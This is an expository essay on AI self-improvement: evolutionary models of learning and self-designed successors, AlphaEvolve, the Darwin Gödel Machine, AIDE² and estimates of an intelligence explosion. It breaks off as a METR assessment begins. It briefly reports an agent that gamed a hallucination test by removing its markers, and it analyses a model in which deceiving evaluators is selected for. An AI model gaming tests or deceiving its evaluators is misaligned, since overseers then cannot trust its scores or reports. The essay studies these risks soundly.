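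The reversal matters more if many individuals are well adapted from the start, because selection then works with little delay. An AI industry that already uses several good designs might gain more by dropping the bad ones than by slowly improving them.

### Does search point the right way?

In the model, every attempt at learning or search moves behaviour towards the optimum, and only the size of the step is uncertain. The agent-directed result depends heavily on this strong assumption. With one variant per generation, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the improvement from 22 generations to 6.2 must come from the second step towards the optimum that the population takes in each generation. Raising the Lamarckian learning rate from 0.10 to about 0.34 would have nearly the same effect.

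The assumption is easier to satisfy in the model than in AI, because behaviour in the model is a single number and a random change has an even chance of moving it in the right direction. A researcher choosing a new AI architecture has far more ways to go wrong and no gradient to follow.

Experiments with AI-driven search suggest that most attempts fail. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) reports on language models that evolved programs for 100 generations. The first 20 generations brought more than three-quarters of the total improvement, roughly what one would expect if each generation closed, on average, a fixed share of the remaining gap. But the improvement came in jumps, with a median of seven breakthroughs per run, so most generations brought no improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which an agent proposed 99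 rewrites of its own code and the system kept seven.

If only 7% of variants are improvements and the evaluator keeps the old version when a variant is worse, the agent-directed population would need about 19 generations instead of 6.2, hardly better than the 22 for learning alone. Additional variants would also be more valuable than the model implies, because ten of them would have about an even chance of including at least one improvement.

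Evolving agents can sometimes work out for themselves which way to change. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) studies agents that choose among three types of behaviour. Each type suits one of three states of the environment, which occur 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. An agent whose type matches the state has four daughters, and any other agent has one.

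At first, agents choose each of three types equally often. Successful agents leave more descendants, so they are overrepresented among a typical agent's ancestors. The type that suits the most common state of the environment makes up about 47% of those ancestors' choices. An agent therefore tends to improve if it shifts its own choices towards those of its ancestors. Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that, on average, this shift is in the direction that increases fitness fastest, even if agents never communicate or observe the environment. The information still comes from selection, because the ancestors' choices are a useful guide only if unsuccessful agents left fewer descendants.

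### The evaluator and the missing mutations

The benefit of adding more variants depends on how accurately the evaluator picks the best one. In the basic model, it always identifies the variant closest to the optimum. If it chose at random, ten variants would be no more useful than one. Real tests fall somewhere in between, and the more variants a developer compares on a noisy test, the more likely it is that the winner was partly lucky.

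Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, which puts the Darwinian population at a disadvantage. Without mutation, the population can never produce a bird that nests high 50% of the time as a step towards 60%, and it can't adapt at all if the right behaviour is missing at the start. Nakashima and Kobayashi's comparison is fairer in this respect. They compared learning from ancestors with two kinds of random mutation in simulations, and learning still raised fitness faster.

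The apparent size of the advantage depends on what "random" means. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) simulated agents that live on a grid and learn when to rest, harvest food or divide. When offspring inherited part of what their parents had learned, the population filled the grid in all 20 runs. When they inherited equally large random changes instead, it did so in at most two of 20.

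However, by one measure, about a quarter of the random change went to situations that the agents could never encounter. Wu and colleagues therefore confined the random changes to the same situations as the learned ones. The population then succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and took an average of 7,160 rounds, compared with 2,290 with learned changes, counting each failure as the full 20,000 rounds. Much of the original difference therefore came from making changes in the right situations, though making them in the right direction still helped.

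### Changing conditions

The environment in Lo and Zhao's model changes once and then stays the same, which favours inheriting what parents have learned. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, tested less stable conditions with simulated soft robots whose bodies evolved while their controllers learned. On rugged ground that changed between generations, robots with inherited learning did better than those without it, however much the ground changed. A good way of walking over one set of bumps also worked on another.

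De Bruin and colleagues then switched the direction the robots had to move every generation. Robots that inherited their parents' learned controllers did worse than those that inherited unlearned ones, because they started out walking the wrong way. Adding a sensor that indicated the right direction restored the advantage of inherited learning. So inherited learning was a disadvantage only when the new conditions conflicted with the old ones and the robots couldn't tell which applied.

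The model's optimum is fixed, and the learning rate and the reach never improve, so the average absolute gain shrinks with each generation. The model is suited to studying how fast a population catches up with a change in its environment, but it can't produce an intelligence explosion. Lo and Zhao leave to future work the case where better systems also get better at improving themselves.

### Generations and days

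Lo and Zhao measure time in generations, which vary greatly in length. At 6.6 generations a day, the bacteria in Lenski's flasks would complete the Darwinian population's 145 generations in 22 days. A company that released a new model every four weeks would need about 25 weeks for 6.2 generations. Selection among the bacteria would therefore take less time, even though each bacterial generation produces far less adaptation.

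The result changes again if a generation means one rewrite of an agent's code. The agent that Srikanth and colleagues describe made its 99 proposals in eight days, so at that rate 6.2 generations would take half a day. At the other extreme, 22 generations of people would take about 550 years.

Search can also make each generation longer, unless agents test variants in parallel. When they test them one after another, the gain per generation has to outweigh the delay. In the example, testing one variant per generation raises the rate from 0.211 to 0.824, a factor of 3.9, so search saves time as long as testing makes a generation less than 3.9 times as long. Wu and colleagues found that in some of their experiments, whether learned or random changes did better depended on whether they stopped new inherited changes after a fixed number of updates or after a fixed time.

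### Searching for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator whose target differs from the true optimum. Learning and search then move behaviour towards that target, while selection still depends on what succeeds in the real environment.

Regret measured against the wrong target falls at exactly the same rate as it would with a correct one, and faster with more variants, so the evaluator's measure doesn't reveal the error. But the agent's true regret settles at the regret of the wrong target itself, not at zero, and extra search only gets the agent there sooner. Lo and Zhao cite a self-modifying agent that earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

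Selection can eventually correct the population, because the adapted lineage still has the optimal behaviour and slowly outgrows the lineage with the wrong target. The long-run rate of correction is twice the regret of the wrong target. A nearly correct target therefore does little harm, but selection takes a very long time to remove that harm.

Suppose the birds' evaluator aims for 0.55 instead of 0.60, with everything else as in the example. The agent-directed population would cut its true regret to 10% of the initial value in six or seven generations, then almost stop improving at about 6%. The adapted lineage would have a growth advantage of only 0.005 per generation, so selection would need nearly 1,900 generations to bring regret down to 1%. A population without learning or search would get there in 145 generations. The agent-directed population would be better off than that population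 for roughly the first hundred generations, and worse off for well over a thousand after that.

Lo and Zhao (2026) give further examples of slow selection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They simulate AI populations whose behaviour changes after people stop controlling which systems reproduce. The median time to approach the behaviour that selection favours ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations if there are fifty AI generations to each human one.

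Even this slow correction requires some of the population to have the right behaviour already. If every developer trained its systems against the same flawed test, selection might have no better-adapted lineage to favour, and in a model without mutation the error would be permanent.

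## What happens when AI systems design their own successors?

In Lo and Zhao's model, agents search for better behaviour, but their ability to search never improves. A system that designs its own successor could change that ability too, because the successor might be a better or worse designer. In April 2026 Harris published a model of evolution for this case, in which each program writes the next one and people decide how much computing each program's descendants receive.

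### A one-way tree

Mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible. A letter that changes from A to G can change back in a later generation, so in the standard mathematical model a population moves among a limited set of genotypes and settles into a stable mix. Harris expects self-designed programs to behave differently, because one round of redesign could change almost everything. The number of programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage would practically never return to an earlier design.

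He therefore replaces the set of genotypes with an infinite tree. The starting program is the root, and each program branches to the successors it might write, each with a probability. People don't control these probabilities, which depend on the program's code, but they do control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing they give to a program's descendants. They might base that amount on how well the program does its other jobs, or on their impression of it after a conversation.

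### Why the fittest program can lose

A program's own fitness is no guide to how fit its successors will be. Suppose program A has fitness 2 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 0.5 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's line is four times the size of B's. But from then on B's line grows by half each generation while A's stays the same size, so B's line is larger from the fifth generation on.

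Harris captures this with the "lineage exponent", the factor by which a program's whole line of descent multiplies per generation in the long run. If F₀ is the program's own fitness, F₁ the average fitness of its line one generation later, and so on:

lineage exponent = (F₀ × F₁ × … × Fₛ₋₁)^(1/s), as the number of generations s grows without limit

The exponent is 1 for program A and 1.5 for program B. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because the parent's line includes the lines of all its descendants and must do at least as well as the best of them. Any branch with a lower exponent than the root eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

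The paper illustrates this with a binary tree. The root has fitness 1, and every program is equally likely to write a better successor or a worse one. A successor's fitness differs from its parent's by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. If every successor in a line is the better one, fitness goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. In this tree, a program's lineage exponent equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach, which is 2 for the root and for its better successor. For the worse successor it is 1, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … never exceeds 1.

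The worse child's line starts with half of the population. Its share falls to 25% in the next generation, then to 10%, then to 4%. The same happens to every line that takes the worse redesign later, so in the long run only the line that always took the better one survives. In this tree, later improvements are too small to make up for one bad redesign, but a line could recover in a tree where they were larger.

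### When fitness rises

Fisher's theorem guarantees rising fitness only when there is no mutation, and in Harris's model there is no general guarantee. His counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program writes exactly one successor and the successor is worse. Because there are no competing programs to select from, fitness can fall to zero. An intelligent program might design a worse one because being useful to people doesn't make a program good at designing other programs. A temporary decline might also be a necessary step towards something better.

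He then finds a condition that does guarantee improvement, which he calls "locking". Every program must have at least some fixed chance, say 10%, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the best value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

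Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs are locked, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Once a program with fitness 1.9 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.9 in every later generation and outgrow all programs with lower fitness. The same reasoning applies to 1.99, 1.999 and so on.

The drawback of this guarantee is that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so hardly any program is designing anything new when fitness reaches its maximum. A looser rule, under which every program has at least a 10% chance of a successor as fit as itself, avoids this but gives a much weaker guarantee. Average fitness can fluctuate forever, and the theorem ensures only that its long-run geometric average is at least 10% of the best reachable value.

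The case without an upper limit on fitness is more relevant to an intelligence explosion. With locking, average fitness in this case reaches arbitrarily high values, but most programs may still be unfit. In one of Harris's examples, each new program is so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring make up most of the population, and most of those offspring are failures. With a 10% chance of locking, almost 90% of programs could be worthless at any given time. The theorem assumes that unlimited fitness is reachable, so none of this is evidence that an explosion will happen. Fitness here is also a share of computing, which people might give to a program for reasons other than its intelligence.

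### Selection for deception

One such reason is that the program has fooled its evaluators. Harris considers a population in which fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. He assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently. He proves that, with locking and an upper limit, both traits converge on their highest reachable values.

If capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2, the highest possible total is 12, which a program reaches only with the maximum of both. The population can't get close to 12 on capability alone. So even a small reward for deception is eventually enough to produce it, although the theorem gives no estimate of how long that would take.

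The result depends on the two assumptions. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, or if evaluators shut down every program they caught doing so, the fittest reachable program might be honest. Harris suggests using objective tests, with no human judgement, to decide which programs reproduce. Systems can learn to game automatic tests too, but such tests at least don't reward skill at misleading people.

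He also warns that high average fitness is not enough if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. Convergence makes bad programs rare, but the few that remain can still do damage.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, or adjust their designs to what other programs and people do. Its tree structure also leaves out merging two codebases or reusing part of an older system, which AI developers do all the time. The theorems describe what happens after unlimited generations, so they may have little bearing on the systems researchers have built so far, which have run for about a hundred rounds.

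### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Those systems follow a method that became well known through FunSearch, a 2023 project at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. FunSearch kept a population of short programs for solving a mathematical problem, had a language model write new versions of the better ones, and scored the results. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of attempts, and didn't benefit from larger language models.

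Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines of code. It needs only thousands of attempts, and stronger language models do improve its results. The two systems worked on different problems, so the comparison is rough, but a drop from millions of attempts to thousands is what one would expect if the variants had become much better than random.

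A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator that scores proposed solutions. AlphaEvolve then puts programs from a database into a prompt, and Gemini language models suggest changes to them. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the best ones join the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two standard techniques that AlphaEvolve can use to keep the population varied. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

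*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that this loop "mimics natural selection", with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. The comparison is accurate for the population, the selection and the descent of one program from another. The mutations are different from those in nature, because the language model has read the code and the problem and suggests changes it has some reason to expect to work. Selection was still needed, though. When the developers removed parts of the system, they found that the evolutionary loop, the information about earlier attempts and the strength of the language models all contributed significantly.

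Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needs 49.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the models it runs on, which matters more for the Singularity hypothesis. It made one frequently used calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%. The calculation therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. AI fed back into AI development in this case, but only weakly.

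Some later gains were larger. Google DeepMind's one-year update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. But each of these is a single improvement to a single program, and doubling the speed once doesn't make the next doubling easier.

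The method also depends on people. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. The search itself takes comparatively little computation and time. The public version has a default of 100 programs per experiment and a maximum of 100,000 programs and seven days, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. The method does not require Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

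### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve rewrites programs that people give it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to the program that does the rewriting. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

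What evolves is the agent program of a coding agent, while the language model that it runs on never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round had four steps:

1. The software chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate language model read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
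3. The parent made this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent took a test, and it joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The archive, the choice of parents and the branching lines of descent are all evolutionary. The second step differs from evolution because it starts from a diagnosis of what went wrong, whereas the bacteria in Lenski's flasks cannot examine why their parents grew slowly.

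Zhang and colleagues ran the process for 80 rounds, producing one new agent in each. On SWE-bench, a test of real problems in open-source software, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The best human-designed open-source agent using the same language model scored 51% on the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a second run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes the agents made to themselves included adding a tool for replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

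The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed to find out which parts mattered. The table shows the percentage of tasks the best agent solved. The Polyglot scores come from a smaller set of tasks than the 30.7% score.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
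| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Parent is always the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

If the first agent makes every change, no agent modifies itself, but the score on SWE-bench still rises by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full method. So a fixed designer that tested its work and kept the good results could achieve nearly two-thirds of the gain without self-improvement.

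Without an archive, almost all of the gain on SWE-bench disappears, as does all of the gain on Polyglot. Most of the archive's benefit comes from being able to go back after a mistake. Always building on the best agent so far raises the SWE-bench score from 23% to 39.7%, and letting weaker agents become parents as well adds another ten points. In the line that led to the final agent, two ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a method that kept only improvements would have discarded them. In this case, at least, the temporary losses that Harris allows for were part of the route to a better design.

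These comparisons are not perfectly fair, because the full method cost about twice as much as the versions without self-modification or an archive. Luck is a less likely explanation for the differences in the table. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small compared with those differences.

The experiment also gives a more direct sign that self-modified agents were better at making modifications. With the full method, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 when the first agent made every change.

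It is less clear how general the improvements were. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues switched the language model in the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, it beat the first agent by only about one percentage point.

Later systems have extended the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how well all of an agent's descendants (its clade) perform, rather than by the agent's own score. This is close to selecting for Harris's lineage exponent. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping an archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents goes further by making the modification procedure editable.

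### Does a better researcher make a better improver?

AIDE², the system from Srikanth and colleagues that made 99 proposals in eight days and kept seven, evolves an agent for AI research rather than general programming. In its inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's code. In its outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so a higher grade reflects a better method rather than a larger budget, and the grade depends on data that the research agent never sees. AIDE² always edits the best version so far, so it has selection and descent but no archive of varied parents to branch from.

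The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Staff at Weco AI, the company behind the project, developed another research agent over two years, and it scored 0.749. Two further runs also brought improvements, one with two accepted rewrites and the other with four. The table compares three agents on outside tests not used for selection. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | First agent | Final agent | Human-designed agent |
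|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

The final agent is clearly better than the human-designed one on programming contests. It also appears to be better on weather forecasting, but there each agent had only three attempts at a single task. The other two differences are small enough to be noise.

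Some of the changes were repairs to a crude starting point. The first agent put the full record of its earlier attempts into every prompt, while the final one used a short summary, which made its prompts up to fifty times shorter. The final agent also switched strategies when it got stuck. One accepted change fixed a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed, so part of the higher grade may come from that fix. The outer agent also proposed evolutionary methods, including island populations with crossover, but dropped them after they scored worse than the existing agent.

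In the main run, however, the human-designed agent wrote all 99 proposals, using a stronger language model, so the improved agents never improved anything themselves. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine works the same way, with the first agent making every change. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting for three runs of 50 steps and compared these with three runs under the human-designed agent.

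The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The evolved agent's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, which might be a real advantage. But Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs, and they say a decisive comparison would be too expensive.

Good's argument requires better machines to be better at designing machines, and this experiment tests that step directly. The agent from step 47 equalled or beat the human-designed agent on all four outside tests, yet it was not measurably better at improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine had more encouraging results, but it compared self-modified agents with a deliberately basic first agent that had only two tools. Surpassing that agent at improving agents is easier than surpassing one that professionals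 have refined for two years.

### What these systems leave unchanged

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AIDE² changes the language model it runs on. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite its model's training script, but they left this for future work because training takes so much computing. In Yudkowsky's terms, these agents have improved their tools and working habits but kept the same brain.

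Improving an agent, the code around a model, can help as much as switching to a stronger model. On programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored 1858 with AIDE²'s final agent, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 with the first agent and the same budget. On machine learning contests, though, Fable 5 got no measurable benefit from the improved agent. If stronger models need less help from the code around them, improving only that code will bring smaller gains as models get better.

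It is also unclear how long the gains would continue. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 rounds and left open whether a longer run would keep improving. AIDE² accepted five rewrites in its first 47 steps and only two in the remaining 52. The main run and both halves of the ignition test continued from the agent at step 47, and all ended with a grade of about 0.78. This plateau could reflect a limit of the test, the language models or the method. It could also be temporary, and a run with only seven improvements is too short to rule that out.

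## Does faster improvement lead to an intelligence explosion?

AIDE²'s research agent improved quickly and then levelled off, at least within its eight-day run. In any system of this kind, better AI gets more research done in a month, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. An intelligence explosion requires the faster research to outweigh the added difficulty over many rounds, and a fast start doesn't show whether it will.

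### A model of AI that does its own research

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of computers. Let R be the cumulative research effort that has gone into AI software. Both start at 1, and a simple model links them:

S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort quadruples efficiency.

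As long as people do all the research, a high r isn't enough for an explosion. A staff of constant size adds the same amount of research each year, so cumulative research takes longer each time to double, and so does efficiency. If AI does all the research instead, and the number of computers stays the same, doubling efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each year doubles too.

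For efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers do the work, so:

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
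| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 40 months | 10 years | about 1,000 years |

When r is 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and even infinitely many would take only about 41 months in total. Efficiency would become infinite at that point, so the model must stop being accurate before then. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

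Suppose a new method makes all research a hundred times faster. All the times in the table shrink by a factor of 100, but the ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same. With r at 0.5, efficiency would rise about a hundredfold in the first year and then only double in the second. If research were ten times slower than in the table and r were 2, an explosion would still happen, after about 34 years. The advantages of gradient descent over random variation, and of short product cycles over human generations, affect how long the first doubling takes. They make an explosion more likely only if they also slow the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

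### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times human research effort has. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask whether better software could cause an explosion without new computers.

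The estimate they consider most relevant comes from the research group Epoch AI, which studied how much computing it took to train image-recognition systems to a given standard. Epoch's central value for r was 1.4, and its 90% range, from 0.8 to 2.4, includes both explosion and slowdown. Its central values for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning problems), 1.6 for how much data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

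These figures measure only efficiency, but better methods also make AI more capable. Allowing for this, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because past gains came while researchers' supply of computers was growing quickly, and that supply would not grow in a software-only explosion.

Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

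| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the extra capability that efficient training allows | 2.8 |
| Count improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Stop the growth in computing for experiments | 3 |
| Take away the chance to try ideas on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Let returns worsen until 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

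The final figure is a median, and their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would speed up after AI takes over the research, at least at first.

The result depends heavily on individual judgements. For example, Davidson and Houlden cut the estimate by a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for the lack of growth in computing for experiments. They didn't cut it further because the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest models, which have grown along with the supply of computers, so laboratories can't run many more of these experiments than before. If they had halved the estimate instead, the remaining steps would have brought it to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

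### How large the acceleration would be

The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and wait for the same computers. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a second exponent, p:

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Their median for p is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. This makes any explosion much more gradual but doesn't change whether one happens, since the doublings still get shorter exactly when r is above 1. With r at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last instead of 71%, and all the doublings together take about ten years instead of 41 months. At their median r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so the acceleration would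 be hard to notice at first.

They nevertheless estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Much of this comes from their assumption that software progress initially becomes eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, when AI takes over the research. If the pace then stayed constant, a year would bring eight years of software progress. They count this as four years of overall progress because they credit software with half of past gains and more computing with the other half.

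AI progress could therefore still be disruptive even if it slows. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this may be similar to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together, but the systems in this case would already be able to do all AI research.

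Software can't improve forever on the same computers, so r must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to automate the research would be between a million and ten quadrillion times less efficient than the best possible software. They assume r falls steadily as that limit approaches. At their median values, progress accelerates at first and begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite, doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement.

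### Experiments and training runs

A shortage of computing power is the most common reason to expect a slowdown. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing the same computers as before would each have very little computing power.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Davidson and Houlden use a formula from economics that lets them do so to some extent:

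research = labour^0.5 × computing^0.5

With fixed computing, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research, and adding more labour always helps. But if each idea takes a fixed amount of computing to test, and the laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, extra researchers add nothing. Past data can't easily distinguish these cases, because laboratories have usually expanded both their staff and their computing.

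Some evidence suggests that computing matters less than the formula implies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, interviewed AI researchers for its scenario *AI 2027*, and the researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22 for computing, rather than 0.5. But the researchers were guessing about a situation they haven't been in, and losing nine-tenths of their computers for a while is different from going years without the usual growth in computing.

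Eth and Davidson add that better software reduces the computing that experiments need, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But some algorithms may have advantages only at a large scale, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of computers would have trouble discovering those.

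Training takes time as well as computing power. A two-month training run doesn't hold back a doubling that takes a year. But in the example with r at 2, the sixth doubling takes only about two months, so training would start to slow progress just as the explosion became fast. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a factor of ten for making the model larger. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

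### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad defines the hypothesis as requiring growth at an accelerating rate, and argues that its defenders haven't justified that part of it. He first argues that the claim that machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people is extraordinary, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence. That standard is fair for the full claim, but much weaker evidence could justify taking seriously the possibility that AI makes three years of progress in one year.

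Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which estimates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The model already includes this effect, and the chip figures show why it isn't decisive. An 18-fold increase means research effort doubled about 4.2 times, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period of roughly four decades. That makes r about 5, so the returns to research stayed far above 1 even though ideas got much harder to find. Chip density didn't explode, because chips weren't doing the research. Thorstad's objection has more force in fields with lower returns, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that most fields have lower returns than software.

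His third objection concerns bottlenecks. If progress depends on several inputs, the slowest one limits the whole. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up a calculation that took only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, which limited the overall gain. The usual reply is that automated researchers would work on whatever was holding them up. They could fix slow code this way, but they couldn't build a new chip factory in a week. The objection is therefore strongest against an explosion that needs new hardware.

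Components on chips are approaching the physical limit of how small they can be, and chip factories cost more and more to build. A software explosion would avoid both problems for a while, because it would use existing computers. How long it could last depends on how inefficient current software is. Davidson and Houlden compare the roughly 10²⁴ calculations in a human's lifetime of learning with the 10²⁸ they assume for training the first AI that can automate research. If both figures are right, AI could become ten thousand times more efficient just by learning as well as people do. But estimates of the brain's computing are very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write software that learns like a brain.

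Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in efficiency would produce only roughly linear growth in intelligence.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. A steady rise in rating therefore produces exponential growth in the odds against the same opponent. The feedback loop depends on how much research the AI can do, which could rise much faster than its score on a test. Thorstad's point still counts against inferring that an AI is a million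 times more intelligent because its software is a million times more efficient.

In support of an intelligence explosion, Chalmers suggested that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and pointed out how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad replies that a pattern within the human range needn't continue far beyond it. AIDE²'s ignition test is a small piece of evidence for Thorstad's view, because the better research agent wasn't measurably better at improving agents.

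Thorstad's objections make a stronger case that nobody has shown r to be above 1 than that r is below 1. He published them before any outside group had measured AI's effect on the pace of research inside a leading laboratory.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the AI company's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing.

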